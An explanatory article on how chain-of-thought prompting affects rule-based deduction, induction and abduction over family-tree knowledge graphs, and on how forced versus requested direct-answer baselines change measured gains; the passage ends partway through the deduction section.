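# Chain-of-thought prompting and rule-based reasoning over knowledge graphs: deduction, induction and abduction in GPT-style models

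## Facts, rules, paths and the prompts that are compared

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get a large language model to write out intermediate steps before answering. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. OpenAI's GPT models, including those behind ChatGPT, are the best-known examples. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems into the prompt with the reasoning written out, and large models then did better on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems.

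Rule-based reasoning over knowledge graphs is older than chain-of-thought prompting. A knowledge graph stores facts in a uniform, searchable format, and if-then rules make it possible to derive further facts from them. Conventional software applies such rules without error. A language model that applies them from a prompt is less reliable, but the task suits experiments because the prompt contains all the rules and facts, so experimenters can check each step the model writes. The effect of having a model write out its steps on this task depends a good deal on the kind of inference and on the words that name the relations.

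### Facts, paths, rules and bindings

A fact in a knowledge graph has a head, a relation and a tail. For example, (Alice, motherOf, Bob) means that Alice, the head, is the mother of Bob, the tail. The order matters, since (Bob, motherOf, Alice) would be a different and false claim. In *SLogic*, a method for learning rules, Le, Son and colleagues (2025) define a knowledge graph as G = (E, R, T), where E is a finite set of entities, R is a finite set of relations, and T ⊆ E × R × E is the set of known facts. A knowledge graph is usually drawn with a dot for each entity and a labelled arrow from head to tail for each fact.

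Take a family with two recorded facts:

(Lisa, sisterOf, Alice)
(Alice, motherOf, Bob)

The second fact starts with Alice, where the first one ended, so together they form a path from Lisa to Bob. A path is any such chain of facts. Dropping the names leaves the sequence of relations, here sisterOf followed by motherOf, and this sequence is what a rule generalises over. The rule for aunts is

sisterOf(x, y) ∧ motherOf(y, z) → auntOf(x, z)

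where ∧ means "and" and x, y and z are variables that can stand for any entity. The part before the arrow is the body of the rule and the part after it is the head. (The word "head" thus has two uses, one for the first entity in a fact and one for the conclusion of a rule.) Each single condition, such as sisterOf(x, y), is an atom. A rule whose body is a path of length L has the general form

r₁(x, z₁) ∧ r₂(z₁, z₂) ∧ … ∧ r_L(z_{L−1}, y) → r(x, y)

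and it replaces a chain of L facts with one direct fact between the two ends. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, a benchmark of short stories about invented families, read the facts behind each answer in this way, as a path through a kinship graph.

To apply a rule, a reasoner must choose an entity for each variable, and this choice is called a binding. The binding x = Lisa, y = Alice, z = Bob turns the body of the aunt rule into the two recorded facts and its head into (Lisa, auntOf, Bob). Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*, call a binding a "substitution" and write that a rule "fires" when every atom of its body, after substitution, is a fact in the graph. A variable must stand for the same entity throughout the rule. If the graph contained only (Lisa, sisterOf, Alice) and (Anna, motherOf, Bob), y would have to be both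 Alice and Anna, so the rule would not fire. Ławrynowicz and colleagues also call a rule safe when every variable in its head occurs in its body. An unsafe rule might establish that Lisa is an aunt without establishing whose.

Rules in real knowledge graphs usually have exceptions. Ławrynowicz and colleagues give the example that someone born in a country speaks its official language, which fails for people who grew up elsewhere. Real graphs are also incomplete, so a missing fact may be false or merely unrecorded. The open-world assumption treats its status as unknown, while the closed-world assumption treats it as false. *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks* (Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz, 2018) defines a statement as true under the closed-world assumption if it is a given fact or can be derived from the given facts by repeatedly applying the rules, and as false otherwise. The main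 experiments on deduction, induction and abduction use artificial family trees with no exceptions or gaps, so every statement has one correct label.

### Three kinds of inference

The division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction goes back to the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, whose *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878) described each kind as a different arrangement of a rule, a case and a result. He called abduction "hypothesis" at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* illustrates this with an urn. The rule is that all the balls in the urn are red, the case is that certain balls came from the urn, and the result is that those balls are red. Deduction goes from rule and case to result, and the result is certain if the rule and the case are true. Induction goes from case and result to rule, and abduction goes from rule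 and result to case. Both can reach a false conclusion from true premises.

*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, still uses this scheme. It compares abductive scores with deductive and inductive ones and concludes that abduction in these models remains at an early stage. The fullest test of all three inferences under different prompts is *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which turned each inference into a task with a fixed answer and used the aunt example in all three.

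For deduction, the model receives facts, rules and a statement, such as "Lisa is Bob's aunt", and must answer True or False. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gets about 50%. A model that picks the wrong rule but still reaches the correct answer gets full credit.

For induction, the rule is missing. The model receives the basic facts of a family, every pair of people in it who stand in the aunt relation, and a template with blanks. It must fill the blanks so that the completed rule accounts for the aunt facts. An answer counts only if it matches the reference rule exactly, and the score is the share of rules that match. The blanks take one of two values each: a parent slot is either "parent" or its inverse, and a gender slot is either male or female. For an aunt rule with three parent slots and one gender slot, this leaves sixteen possible fillings, a much smaller problem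 than inventing a rule from nothing. (The sample aunt template in the paper's appendix has only two parent slots, one fewer than the aunt rule in the same appendix needs.)

For abduction, the model receives all the facts and rules, along with an observation that is always true, here that Lisa is Bob's aunt. It must name the one rule and the particular facts that explain the observation. Tang and colleagues score this by proof accuracy, the share of answers that exactly match a correct proof. One extra or missing fact makes an answer wrong, so a guess almost never succeeds. The task is narrower than what Peirce meant by abduction, because the model only has to find the explanation in the prompt, not conjecture, for example, that Lisa and Alice might be sisters.

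The raw percentages for the three tasks therefore can't be compared directly, since a score of 50% is worthless in deduction but would be very good in abduction.

### Four prompts

A direct prompt requests the answer but no reasoning. Researchers often call it "zero-shot" because it contains no solved examples. In Tang and colleagues' deduction task, the prompt lists the rules, the facts and the statement, and ends with "The answer (True or False) is:".

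Zero-shot chain of thought also has no examples, but it adds an instruction to reason. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) proposed the wording that became standard, "Let's think step by step". In the first stage, the experimenters put this phrase at the start of the model's answer, and the model continues with its reasoning. In the second, they feed the question and reasoning back in with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and take the answer from what follows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a GPT-3 model from 10.4% to 40.7%.

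Few-shot chain of thought is the original method of Wei and colleagues. The prompt contains several demonstrations, each a solved example with its reasoning written out. The fourth condition combines zero-shot and few-shot chain of thought. Tang and colleagues call it "Zero-Plus-Few-Shot-CoT" but print no separate prompt for it. The name comes from Kojima and colleagues, who inserted "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer in every demonstration. On GSM8K, their GPT-3 model reached 48.7% with eight demonstrations and 51.5% with the phrase added to them.

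| Prompt | Solved examples | Instruction to reason | Where Tang and colleagues report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | None | All three tasks, both models |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | None | "Let's think step by step" | All three tasks, both models |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Several, with reasoning | None beyond the examples | Deduction and abduction, both models |
| Combined | Several, with reasoning | The phrase, inside each example | Deduction, ChatGPT only |

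Induction thus has no few-shot result, and any conclusion about worked examples rests on the other two tasks.

Two details of the wording affect what can be concluded from comparing the direct and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts. First, the two prompts are identical in induction and abduction except for the step-by-step phrase at the end, but in deduction they also differ in small ways. The chain-of-thought version has an extra sentence in its opening instruction and refers to "the following statement" where the direct version has "the unknown fact". Second, the direct prompt for deduction already tells the model to select one rule and a few facts before predicting True or False. A chat model may respond by reasoning aloud even without the step-by-step phrase.

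Tang and colleagues wrote five demonstrations for abduction by hand. For deduction, they had a model answer random questions under the step-by-step phrase and used its output without filtering. The first demonstration in their appendix correctly concludes that a woman named Amelie is the great-aunt of Jonathan, but it uses a fact that makes Amelie a parent of Thomas, while the tree lists the two as children of the same father. A model that copied this example closely would learn how to lay out an answer, but also a faulty way of reaching it.

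### The Symbolic Tree test

The test data are family trees of a kind that Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz designed. The only given facts are each person's gender and who is a parent of whom. All other relations, from fatherhood to second cousins, must be derived from rules covering 28 family relations. Any two people can be paired under any relation, so a tree of 12 people has 12 × 12 × 28 = 4,032 possible statements. For most relations, fewer than three percent of the statements are true.

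Tang and colleagues sampled ten trees to make the Symbolic Tree dataset. Each tree has 26 entities, about 35 basic facts, 28 inferred relations, and 300 true and 300 false statements, for about 6,000 statements in total. The 35 basic facts appear to exclude gender. The one tree that the appendix prints in full has 27 people, with 27 gender facts and 36 parent facts, so 63 facts and 28 rules precede the question.

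Using equal numbers of true and false statements removes the skew in the original data, where a model could score well by always answering False. The experimenters made each false statement by replacing the head or tail of a true one with a random person. Some of these are easy to reject when the relation names are familiar. For instance, a reader can tell from Jonathan's gender that the printed example "Jonathan is aunt of Thomas" is false, without consulting the tree.

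Each inferred relation has exactly one rule, and the body of that rule mentions only parentOf and gender. The aunt rule in the test is therefore longer than the one above:

parentOf(B, A) ∧ parentOf(B, C) ∧ parentOf(C, D) ∧ female(A) → auntOf(A, D)

The rule applies to Lisa only if the tree includes a parent of both sisters, say Carol. Then B = Carol, A = Lisa, C = Alice and D = Bob, and the proof uses four facts instead of the short version's two. If Carol's husband is also in the tree, there is a second proof through him, and either counts as correct in abduction scoring. Each proof applies only one rule, so a model never has to derive a new fact and use it in another rule. It does have to pick the right rule out of 28 and bind the variables in up to seven conditions, the number in the rules for second cousins. Tang and colleagues also tried splitting long rules into chains of short ones,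 but chose the long form because the models did better with it.

The rule as printed does not require A and C to be different people, so it also applies when both are Alice, which makes Alice the aunt of her own son. Human readers add the missing condition from what they know about aunts.

Tang and colleagues gave the relations either their familiar names or arbitrary symbols, so that parentOf became r3 and auntOf became r12. They tried both logical notation and English sentences in each condition and kept the format in which the models scored better, which was logical notation for the symbols and English for the familiar names. In all 28 English rules in the appendix, the conclusion contains a variable that does not occur in the body. The rule for sisters, for example, makes B a parent of both A and C and requires A to be female, but concludes that "A is sister of D". Ławrynowicz and colleagues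 call such rules unsafe. If the models received the rules in this form, the rules in the familiar-name condition did not literally yield the right conclusions, and the models had to correct them from their own knowledge of families.

The models are ChatGPT and GPT-4, used through OpenAI's API at temperature zero. At that setting the model picks the most probable next word each time, so repeated runs give nearly the same answer. Both models date from 2023 and OpenAI has replaced them several times since, so their scores do not show what current models can do.

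### The logic-based comparison

Tang and colleagues also ran conventional programs on the same family trees they gave the language models. For deduction, the program lists the paths between the two people in a statement and checks whether any rule for the relation applies along one of them. One printed statement is that Tobias is a boy cousin of David. The cousin rule requires a grandparent of Tobias to have a child who is a parent of David. Tobias's mother is Nina, and her parents are Thomas and Luisa, whose other children are Helga and Patrick. David's parents, Alina and Nico, are not children of Thomas and Luisa, so the rule does not apply, and the statement is false under the closed-world assumption. Tobias is instead a cousin of David's mother, since Alina is Patrick's daughter.

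For abduction, the program looks up the rule for the observed relation and collects every path that satisfies it. The facts on such a path, together with the rule, form the proof.

These programs score 100% on both tasks, so the prompt contains all the information a language model needs to answer correctly. The English versions of the rules may be an exception, because the stray variable breaks the literal derivation.

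Induction is different, because the comparison there is AMIE+, a general program for mining rules from knowledge graphs. The AMIE family of programs, as Ławrynowicz and colleagues describe it, begins with a rule that has a head and an empty body, such as "→ auntOf(x, z)", and grows it one atom at a time. It might add sisterOf(x, y), which brings in a new variable, and then motherOf(y, z), which ties that variable to the rest. It drops candidates that account for too few of the known facts, and it rates the others by their confidence:

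confidence = (pairs that satisfy both body and head) / (pairs that satisfy the body)

If a rule's body holds for ten pairs of people, and nine of those pairs are aunt and nephew or niece, the rule has a confidence of 0.9.

AMIE+ recovered 57.1% of the reference rules, an average of 16 out of 28 per tree, with a range from 13 to 19. It probably missed the others partly because of their length. The number of candidate rules grows rapidly with each added atom, and the original AMIE stops at three atoms by default. If the head counts as one of the three, only the rules for mother, father, daughter and son are short enough. The 57.1% is not an upper limit for the task, since a program that tried every way of filling in the template against the facts of the tree could well do better than a general-purpose miner like AMIE+.

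## How the effect of a step-by-step prompt is measured

The effect of a step-by-step prompt is the difference between two scores:

gain = accuracy with the prompt − accuracy of a direct answer

Researchers test the same model on the same questions with the step-by-step prompt and with a request for a direct answer, then report the difference in accuracy in percentage points. On GSM8K, Kojima and colleagues obtained 40.7% with the prompt and 10.4% with direct answers, a gain of 30.3 points. The direct-answer score is harder to obtain, because a model that reads "Let's think step by step" will usually write out steps, but asking for only the answer does not guarantee that a model will write no reasoning.

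Small changes to the direct prompt can also change the result. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests with two closing phrases, one that named the expected form of the answer and a plain "The answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, direct answers scored 12.7% with the tailored phrase and 54.3% with the plain one, while step-by-step answers scored 54.8% and 52.3%. The step-by-step prompt therefore raised the score by 42.1 points with the tailored phrase and lowered it by 2.0 points with the plain one. Guessing gets about 50% on such questions, so a score of 12.7% probably means that most replies contained no usable yes or no.

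### Why written steps could help

Before 2022, researchers who wanted a model to produce intermediate steps trained it on many worked solutions, which are expensive to write. Wei and colleagues, and a few months later Kojima and colleagues, introduced prompts that made this training unnecessary.

A language model generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text so far, so it can use intermediate results it has already written down. Suppose the question is whether Lisa is Bob's aunt, in a family tree that records only gender and parenthood. To answer immediately, the model has to select the aunt rule and work out that Carol is a parent of both Lisa and Alice and that Alice is a parent of Bob before it produces its first word. If it writes out its steps, "Carol is a parent of Lisa and Alice" is already in the text when it turns to Alice's children. Writing out the steps also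 means that longer problems get longer answers, and so more computation. The drawback is that mistaken steps stay in the text too and can affect later ones.

Wei and colleagues tested which of these features matters. In one variant, the models wrote a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem before answering. This gave them extra computation but no intermediate results, and they scored about the same as when they answered directly. In another variant, the models wrote their reasoning after the answer. This should have helped if the worked examples merely reminded a model of relevant knowledge, but scores again stayed near the baseline. The steps apparently need to have meaningful content and come before the answer. Only models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) benefited from the steps. Smaller models wrote fluent but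 illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly.

Wei and colleagues used a baseline prompt with the same solved examples but without the reasoning, because examples can raise a score even when they contain no reasoning. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 model that Kojima and colleagues tested scored 17.7% with no examples, 33.8% with eight examples that showed only answers, and 93.0% with eight that showed the reasoning. Comparing the last figure with the first would overstate the effect of the reasoning by about 16 points.

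### The 2024 meta-analysis

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected published gains from chain-of-thought prompting. Of the 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, they kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. In 110 of these, they found 1,218 experiments that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct prompt on the same model and dataset. Where a paper had tried several prompts of one kind, they took the best.

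Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as tracking a series of coin flips), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logical reasoning. Accuracy across these three categories together rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. In all other categories it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%, which Sprague and colleagues did not count as a success because a chain of thought also takes more computation.

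"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested 14 models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but by close to zero on commonsense questions. The paper's review of earlier studies showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or in the model's reply.

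Applying rules to a knowledge graph does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. Sprague and colleagues counted deduction as logical reasoning, but they grouped question answering over a supplied knowledge graph with reading comprehension, which was not among the three categories that gained from step-by-step prompting. The Symbolic Tree test has elements of both, so their averages suggest a modest gain at most.

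Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of the work the written steps improve. They had models first turn each problem into a formal plan, either a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical formulas for logic problems. The model then answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step, or conventional software executed it. For logic problems, the software was Z3, an automatic theorem prover. On many datasets, answering directly from the plan produced little of the gain, and most of it appeared only when the model worked through the steps. The software did better still in most settings. The researchers concluded that chain of thought is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. The programs that Tang and colleagues ran on the family trees for deduction and abduction are such solvers.

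These models are now at least two years old, so the sizes of the gains are of historical interest. The method also has a weakness. In their own tests, Sprague and colleagues asked for an immediate answer and checked that, on average, it came early in the output. Models could still have reasoned first in many replies, since nothing prevented it.

### Requested and forced baselines

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. The experimenters had asked for the final answer, shown examples with answers alone, or just posed the question. The models may not have reasoned in all 16 cases.

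Ariel and colleagues call a direct answer obtained in this way the requested baseline. In a forced baseline, the tester instead writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the model off shortly afterwards. In their experiments, the opening was the command that starts a box around the final answer, and the model could add at most 16 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so the model could give a number but had too little space to reason step by step. One model, asked to divide 10 by ⅔ and give only the final answer, replied with 84 tokens that included its working. Its forced reply to the same question had 12 tokens.

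Ariel and colleagues ran 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters. Each model answered every question with a step-by-step prompt, with a request for the answer alone, and with a forced answer, using 24 versions of the surrounding prompt. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH-500, and the logic and language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. They held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to test their findings. Its questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

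Let w be the share of a model's requested answers that run past 16 tokens. It averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, and individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. A language model acting as judge read 2,525 of the requested answers and found a step of reasoning in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons without being asked to.

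The wording of the request had a large effect on answer length. On GSM8K, every requested answer was long when the prompt did not mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings tested.

The clearest single case is Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship model, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. A user gains the 2.7 points by asking for steps instead of the bare answer. The 16.0 points are closer to what written reasoning contributes to accuracy, because the model reasoned in most of its responses even when asked for only the answer.

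Changing the baseline also reversed which model gained more from step-by-step prompting in about one in five pairs of the 29 models. It also affects the claim, made by Wei and colleagues and by Kojima and colleagues, that larger models benefit more. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven of eight series of models under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose with size in six series under the requested baseline and eight under the forced one.

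Prompting with examples gave the most striking reversal. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions with their answers, but no reasoning, before the real question. The examples lowered accuracy by an average of 5.67 points for requested answers but raised it by 2.87 points for forced answers. They showed the models that only a number was wanted, and w dropped from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples therefore suppressed reasoning that had been helping when answers were requested, but were mildly useful when answers were forced, because there was no reasoning to suppress.

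Examples can also raise a score just by teaching the model the answer format. On BIG-Bench Hard, the same five-example prompt raised requested accuracy by 21.72 points when only answers in the prescribed box counted, but by 1.42 points when correct answers in other formats also counted.

### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

Ariel and colleagues offer a simple correction. Let C be accuracy with the step-by-step prompt, F forced accuracy and R requested accuracy. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as step-by-step answers and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Then

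R ≈ w × C + (1 − w) × F

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R ≈ (1 − w) × (C − F)

The gain over the requested baseline is thus the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by the share of short answers. On the 398 MATH-500 questions, Qwen4-Max already reasoned at length in 79% of its requested answers (w), so the step-by-step prompt could add much only to the other 21%. The estimated gain is 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, and the measured gain was 2.7.

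The same calculation works about as well on the 100 questions per benchmark that Qwen4-Max and the other models were all tested on. The table gives Qwen4-Max's accuracies and w in percent, and the gains in percentage points, computed from unrounded scores. For HotpotQA, w counts answers longer than 64 tokens.

| Benchmark | Forced (F) | Requested (R) | Step by step (C) | w | Gain over forced | Estimated gain over requested | Measured gain over requested |
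|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.2 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 76 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 83.9 | 95.5 | 98.9 | 76 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75.9 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 39 | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.9 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The assumptions hold only roughly. Across all 29 models on MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for step-by-step answers to the same questions. Still, the correction reduced the number of model pairs that the forced and requested baselines ordered differently on MATH-500 from 84 to 24, out of 406. On GSM8K the number fell from 83 to 48. The correction did not help on HotpotQA, where many of the answers are long names, so the length of a reply is a poor sign of whether it contains reasoning.

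Estimating the forced gain by reversing the formula is also risky. The 2.7 points and the 79% alone give an estimate of 2.7 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 12.9 points, but Ariel and colleagues measured 16.0. As w approaches 100%, the divisor approaches zero, so small errors in the measured gain cause very large errors in the estimate.

The forced baseline also has faults. When asked for a direct answer, one of the 29 models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote long replies to only 4% of MATH-500 questions and scored 36.2%. When the testers began its reply, it scored 50.7%, so starting the reply evidently changed something other than the amount of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning. They recommend that researchers state how they obtained the direct answer and report w, which requires only the lengths of the replies.

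### The baseline in the 2023 rule experiments

In the Symbolic Tree experiments, adding the step-by-step phrase changed scores by about −4 to +7 points, depending on the model, the task and how the relations were named. Tang and colleagues noted that the difference was small when the relations were arbitrary symbols. They suggested that ChatGPT had already been trained on similar tasks with chain of thought, had memorised the instruction, and followed it even when the prompt left it out.

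By the standard of Ariel and colleagues, the baseline that Tang and colleagues use is a requested one. In deduction and abduction, the instruction to select a rule and facts encourages the model to name them before answering, and the settings that Tang and colleagues list include no limit on reply length. But the answer cue at the end of the prompt encourages a short reply, and w, the share of baseline replies that already reason step by step, is unknown. If the correction holds, a measured gain of 3 points could correspond to a gain over a forced baseline of 3 points (if w was 0%), 6 points (50%) or 30 points (90%).

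The choice of prompt also narrowed the gap a little. Tang and colleagues tested three direct prompts for deduction on one family tree and kept the best, which tells the model to select a rule and facts. The three prompts scored 54.5%, 51.5% and 53.8%. These differences are about as large as many of the gains that the experiments were meant to detect. With 600 statements in a tree, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the ranking of the prompts may be due to chance.

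Tang and colleagues cite *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) for their explanation from training. In that study, ChatGPT scored 75.8% on GSM8K when given only the question, 44.0% when an answer cue was added, and 74.4% when "Let's think step by step" was added instead. ChatGPT wrote out its working without being asked, so the step-by-step phrase added nothing, while the cue probably made it answer too early. Chen and colleagues conjectured that ChatGPT had been trained on arithmetic problems with step-by-step solutions. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 report acknowledged using training data from GSM8K.

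Chen and colleagues' other results are evidence against extending this explanation to rules. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, ChatGPT got 2.6% from the question alone and 70.4% with the step-by-step phrase. When it had to keep track of three objects as people swapped them, the phrase raised accuracy from 27.7% to 58.9%. ChatGPT tended not to reason unprompted on such tasks, and Chen and colleagues inferred that its training had not included them together with step-by-step solutions. Deriving r12 from r3 in an invented notation looks more like these puzzles than like school arithmetic. If ChatGPT reasoned in its direct answers about family trees, the instruction to select a rule and facts is a more likely cause than a memorised habit.

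Habits from training also cannot explain why the scores were low under both prompts. When the relations were arbitrary symbols, ChatGPT scored only 55.7% in deduction with the step-by-step phrase, less than six points above guessing, so even a baseline with no written steps could hardly have shown a larger gain. In abduction it scored below 5% with the phrase, which limits the gain in the same way. Its written steps helped little on these tasks, whether or not its direct answers also contained some. GPT-4 scored higher with the phrase, so a larger gain could be hidden, and the small differences between its scores are harder to interpret.

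Tang and colleagues compare few-shot chain of thought with a direct prompt that has no examples. They do not include the condition Wei and colleagues used, in which the prompt has examples but no reasoning, so the improvement from examples combines the effect of the written steps with the effect of seeing the task and the answer format. This matters most in abduction, where the score requires an exact list of rule and fact numbers and every example ends with such a list.

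A forced baseline would have been easy to add for deduction, where the answer is a single word. It is harder to design for abduction and induction because the answers are longer. A proof for a second cousin lists one rule and seven facts, which would not fit into 16 tokens, and a completed rule is longer still. Ariel and colleagues had the same problem with the long names in HotpotQA and allowed 64 tokens there. In abduction, the direct answer also contains much of what a chain of thought would contain, because the answer is the rule and facts that justify the conclusion.

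### Models that reason by default

The problem is greater for today's models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. These models produce a reasoning trace before the visible reply, and even a one-word answer may follow a very long trace. A tester can therefore no longer tell from the length of the reply whether the model reasoned, and has to count the trace as well. For Qwen4-Max, Ariel and colleagues confirmed that the provider had billed them for no reasoning tokens. The forced baseline also needs an interface that lets the tester write the start of the reply, and Sprague and colleagues had already found in 2024 that the commercial models they tested, including GPT-4o, could not handle this.

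One can still test the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to a reasoning model's prompt. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) did a test of this kind in *Prompting Science Report 2*. Ariel and colleagues summarise its result as a negligible benefit for reasoning models and a larger one for other models, especially older or smaller ones. The negligible benefit means that the instruction is redundant, not that the reasoning is, since the model reasons in both conditions. The finding about other models rests on requested baselines, which understate the gain of any model that reasons unasked.

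Some open-weight models still have a switch for their reasoning mode, so the effect of the mode itself can be measured. Ariel and colleagues ran eight of these models on GSM8K. Average accuracy was 43.1% with forced answers, 56.6% with requested answers and 84.6% with the mode on, a gain of 41.5 points over forced answers and 28.0 over requested ones. Ordinary step-by-step prompting with the mode off reached 95.5%. Much of its lead over reasoning mode came from a length cap, which cut off 11.4% of the reasoning-mode outputs.

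When a model's reasoning cannot be switched off, researchers can vary the amount by setting a budget for the length of the trace, as some have done with kinship problems. They can also check the written steps of a single answer, without a baseline, to see whether the model chose the right rule, bound its variables correctly and cited facts that are in the graph.

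## Deduction: deciding whether a fact follows

Deciding whether a statement about a family tree is true takes several steps, and writing out the steps should help with some of them more than others.

### Applying a rule to a statement

One of the statements that Tang and colleagues print is r27(Nico, Stefan), in arbitrary symbols. To judge it, a reasoner looks for a rule with r27 in its head. Only one of the 28 rules qualifies:

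r3(B, A) ∧ r3(C, B) ∧ r1(A) → r27(A, C)

Matching the rule's head to the statement binds A to Nico and C to Stefan but leaves B unbound. B could be Emily or Konstantin, because r3(Emily, Nico) and r3(Konstantin, Nico) are both facts in the tree. The tree also contains r3(Stefan, Emily) but not r3(Stefan, Konstantin), so B must be Emily. The last condition, r1(Nico), is also a fact, so the statement is true. In ordinary language, the statement means that Nico is Stefan's grandson.

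Another printed statement, r9(Thomas, Claudia), means that Thomas is Claudia's grandfather. The rule for r9 needs a child of Thomas who is a parent of Claudia. Thomas has three children, Helga, Nina and Patrick, and none of them is a parent of Claudia. Every binding fails, so the answer is False. (Claudia is actually Thomas's aunt.)

A statement is false only if every binding fails, so a reasoner that stops searching too early will tend to reject true statements.

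Finding the rule mostly means matching a label, and writing out steps should help little with that. Binding the rule's open variables is harder to do in one step. The grandson rule leaves one variable open, while the rules for second cousins leave five, and each choice limits the next. Because a model can reuse what it has written, written steps should help most with long rules, provided the model copies the rule and the facts correctly.

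### Scores on the family trees

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the Symbolic Tree test, where guessing gets about 50%.

| Model | Relation names | Direct | Zero-shot chain of thought | Few-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Arbitrary symbols | 52.6 | 55.7 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4 | Arbitrary symbols | 68.8 | 71.1 | 67.6 |
| ChatGPT | Familiar names | 66.1 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
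| GPT-4 | Familiar names | 79.2 | 86.2 | 91.1 |

With arbitrary symbols, ChatGPT was barely better than chance under any prompt. The step-by-step phrase raised its score by 3.1 points, a small gain but probably a real one, since it appeared on eight of the ten trees. GPT-4 did much better, but the phrase added only 2.3 points, and with the worked examples it scored slightly lower than with the direct prompt.

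Written steps made a large difference only for GPT-4 with familiar names. Its error rate fell from 20.8% with the direct prompt to 13.8% with the phrase and 8.9% with worked examples.

Tang and colleagues report these scores for each tree only for ChatGPT. GPT-4's 67.6% also appears in a separate comparison that seems to use only the first tree, so some of the GPT-4 averages may come from fewer than ten trees. If they come from one tree of 600 statements, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of two to three points. In that case, the 2.3-point gain with symbols could be chance, but the gains of 7.0 and 11.9 points with familiar names would be too large to be chance.

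ChatGPT was also tested with the combined prompt and scored 67.2% with familiar names, about the same as with examples alone. With symbols, its score is 55.7% in the main results, but the ten tree scores average 54.0%.

On one tree with arbitrary symbols, ChatGPT scored 55.6% with worked examples that a model had generated, 53.6% after the experimenters filtered out examples with mistakes, and 40.7% with examples they had written by hand. (The filter was imperfect, since one surviving example wrongly makes Helga a parent of David.) The hand-written examples work through the possible bindings one by one, which is the correct method, yet ChatGPT scored below the 50% expected from guessing. A likely cause is that many of the replies never reached a usable answer. ChatGPT may also have copied the "True" that ends every printed hand-written example, but always answering "True" would have scored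 50%.

ChatGPT may struggle partly because it has to search a long list of facts. When Tang and colleagues gave it the full list, again on one tree with symbols, it scored 52.6% answering directly and 56.1% answering step by step. When they gave it only the facts relevant to each statement, it scored 50.8% and 59.5%. The gain from written steps thus rose from 3.5 to 8.7 points, as expected if the steps help with binding once there are fewer candidates to go through. One tree is too small a sample to be sure that the increase is real.

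### Whether written steps hurt with familiar names

Tang and colleagues claim that zero-shot chain of thought helps with arbitrary symbols but hurts with familiar names. They explain this with psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). On this view, a model can answer well by intuition when the words are familiar, so deliberate steps interfere. It can't rely on intuition with symbols, so the steps help.

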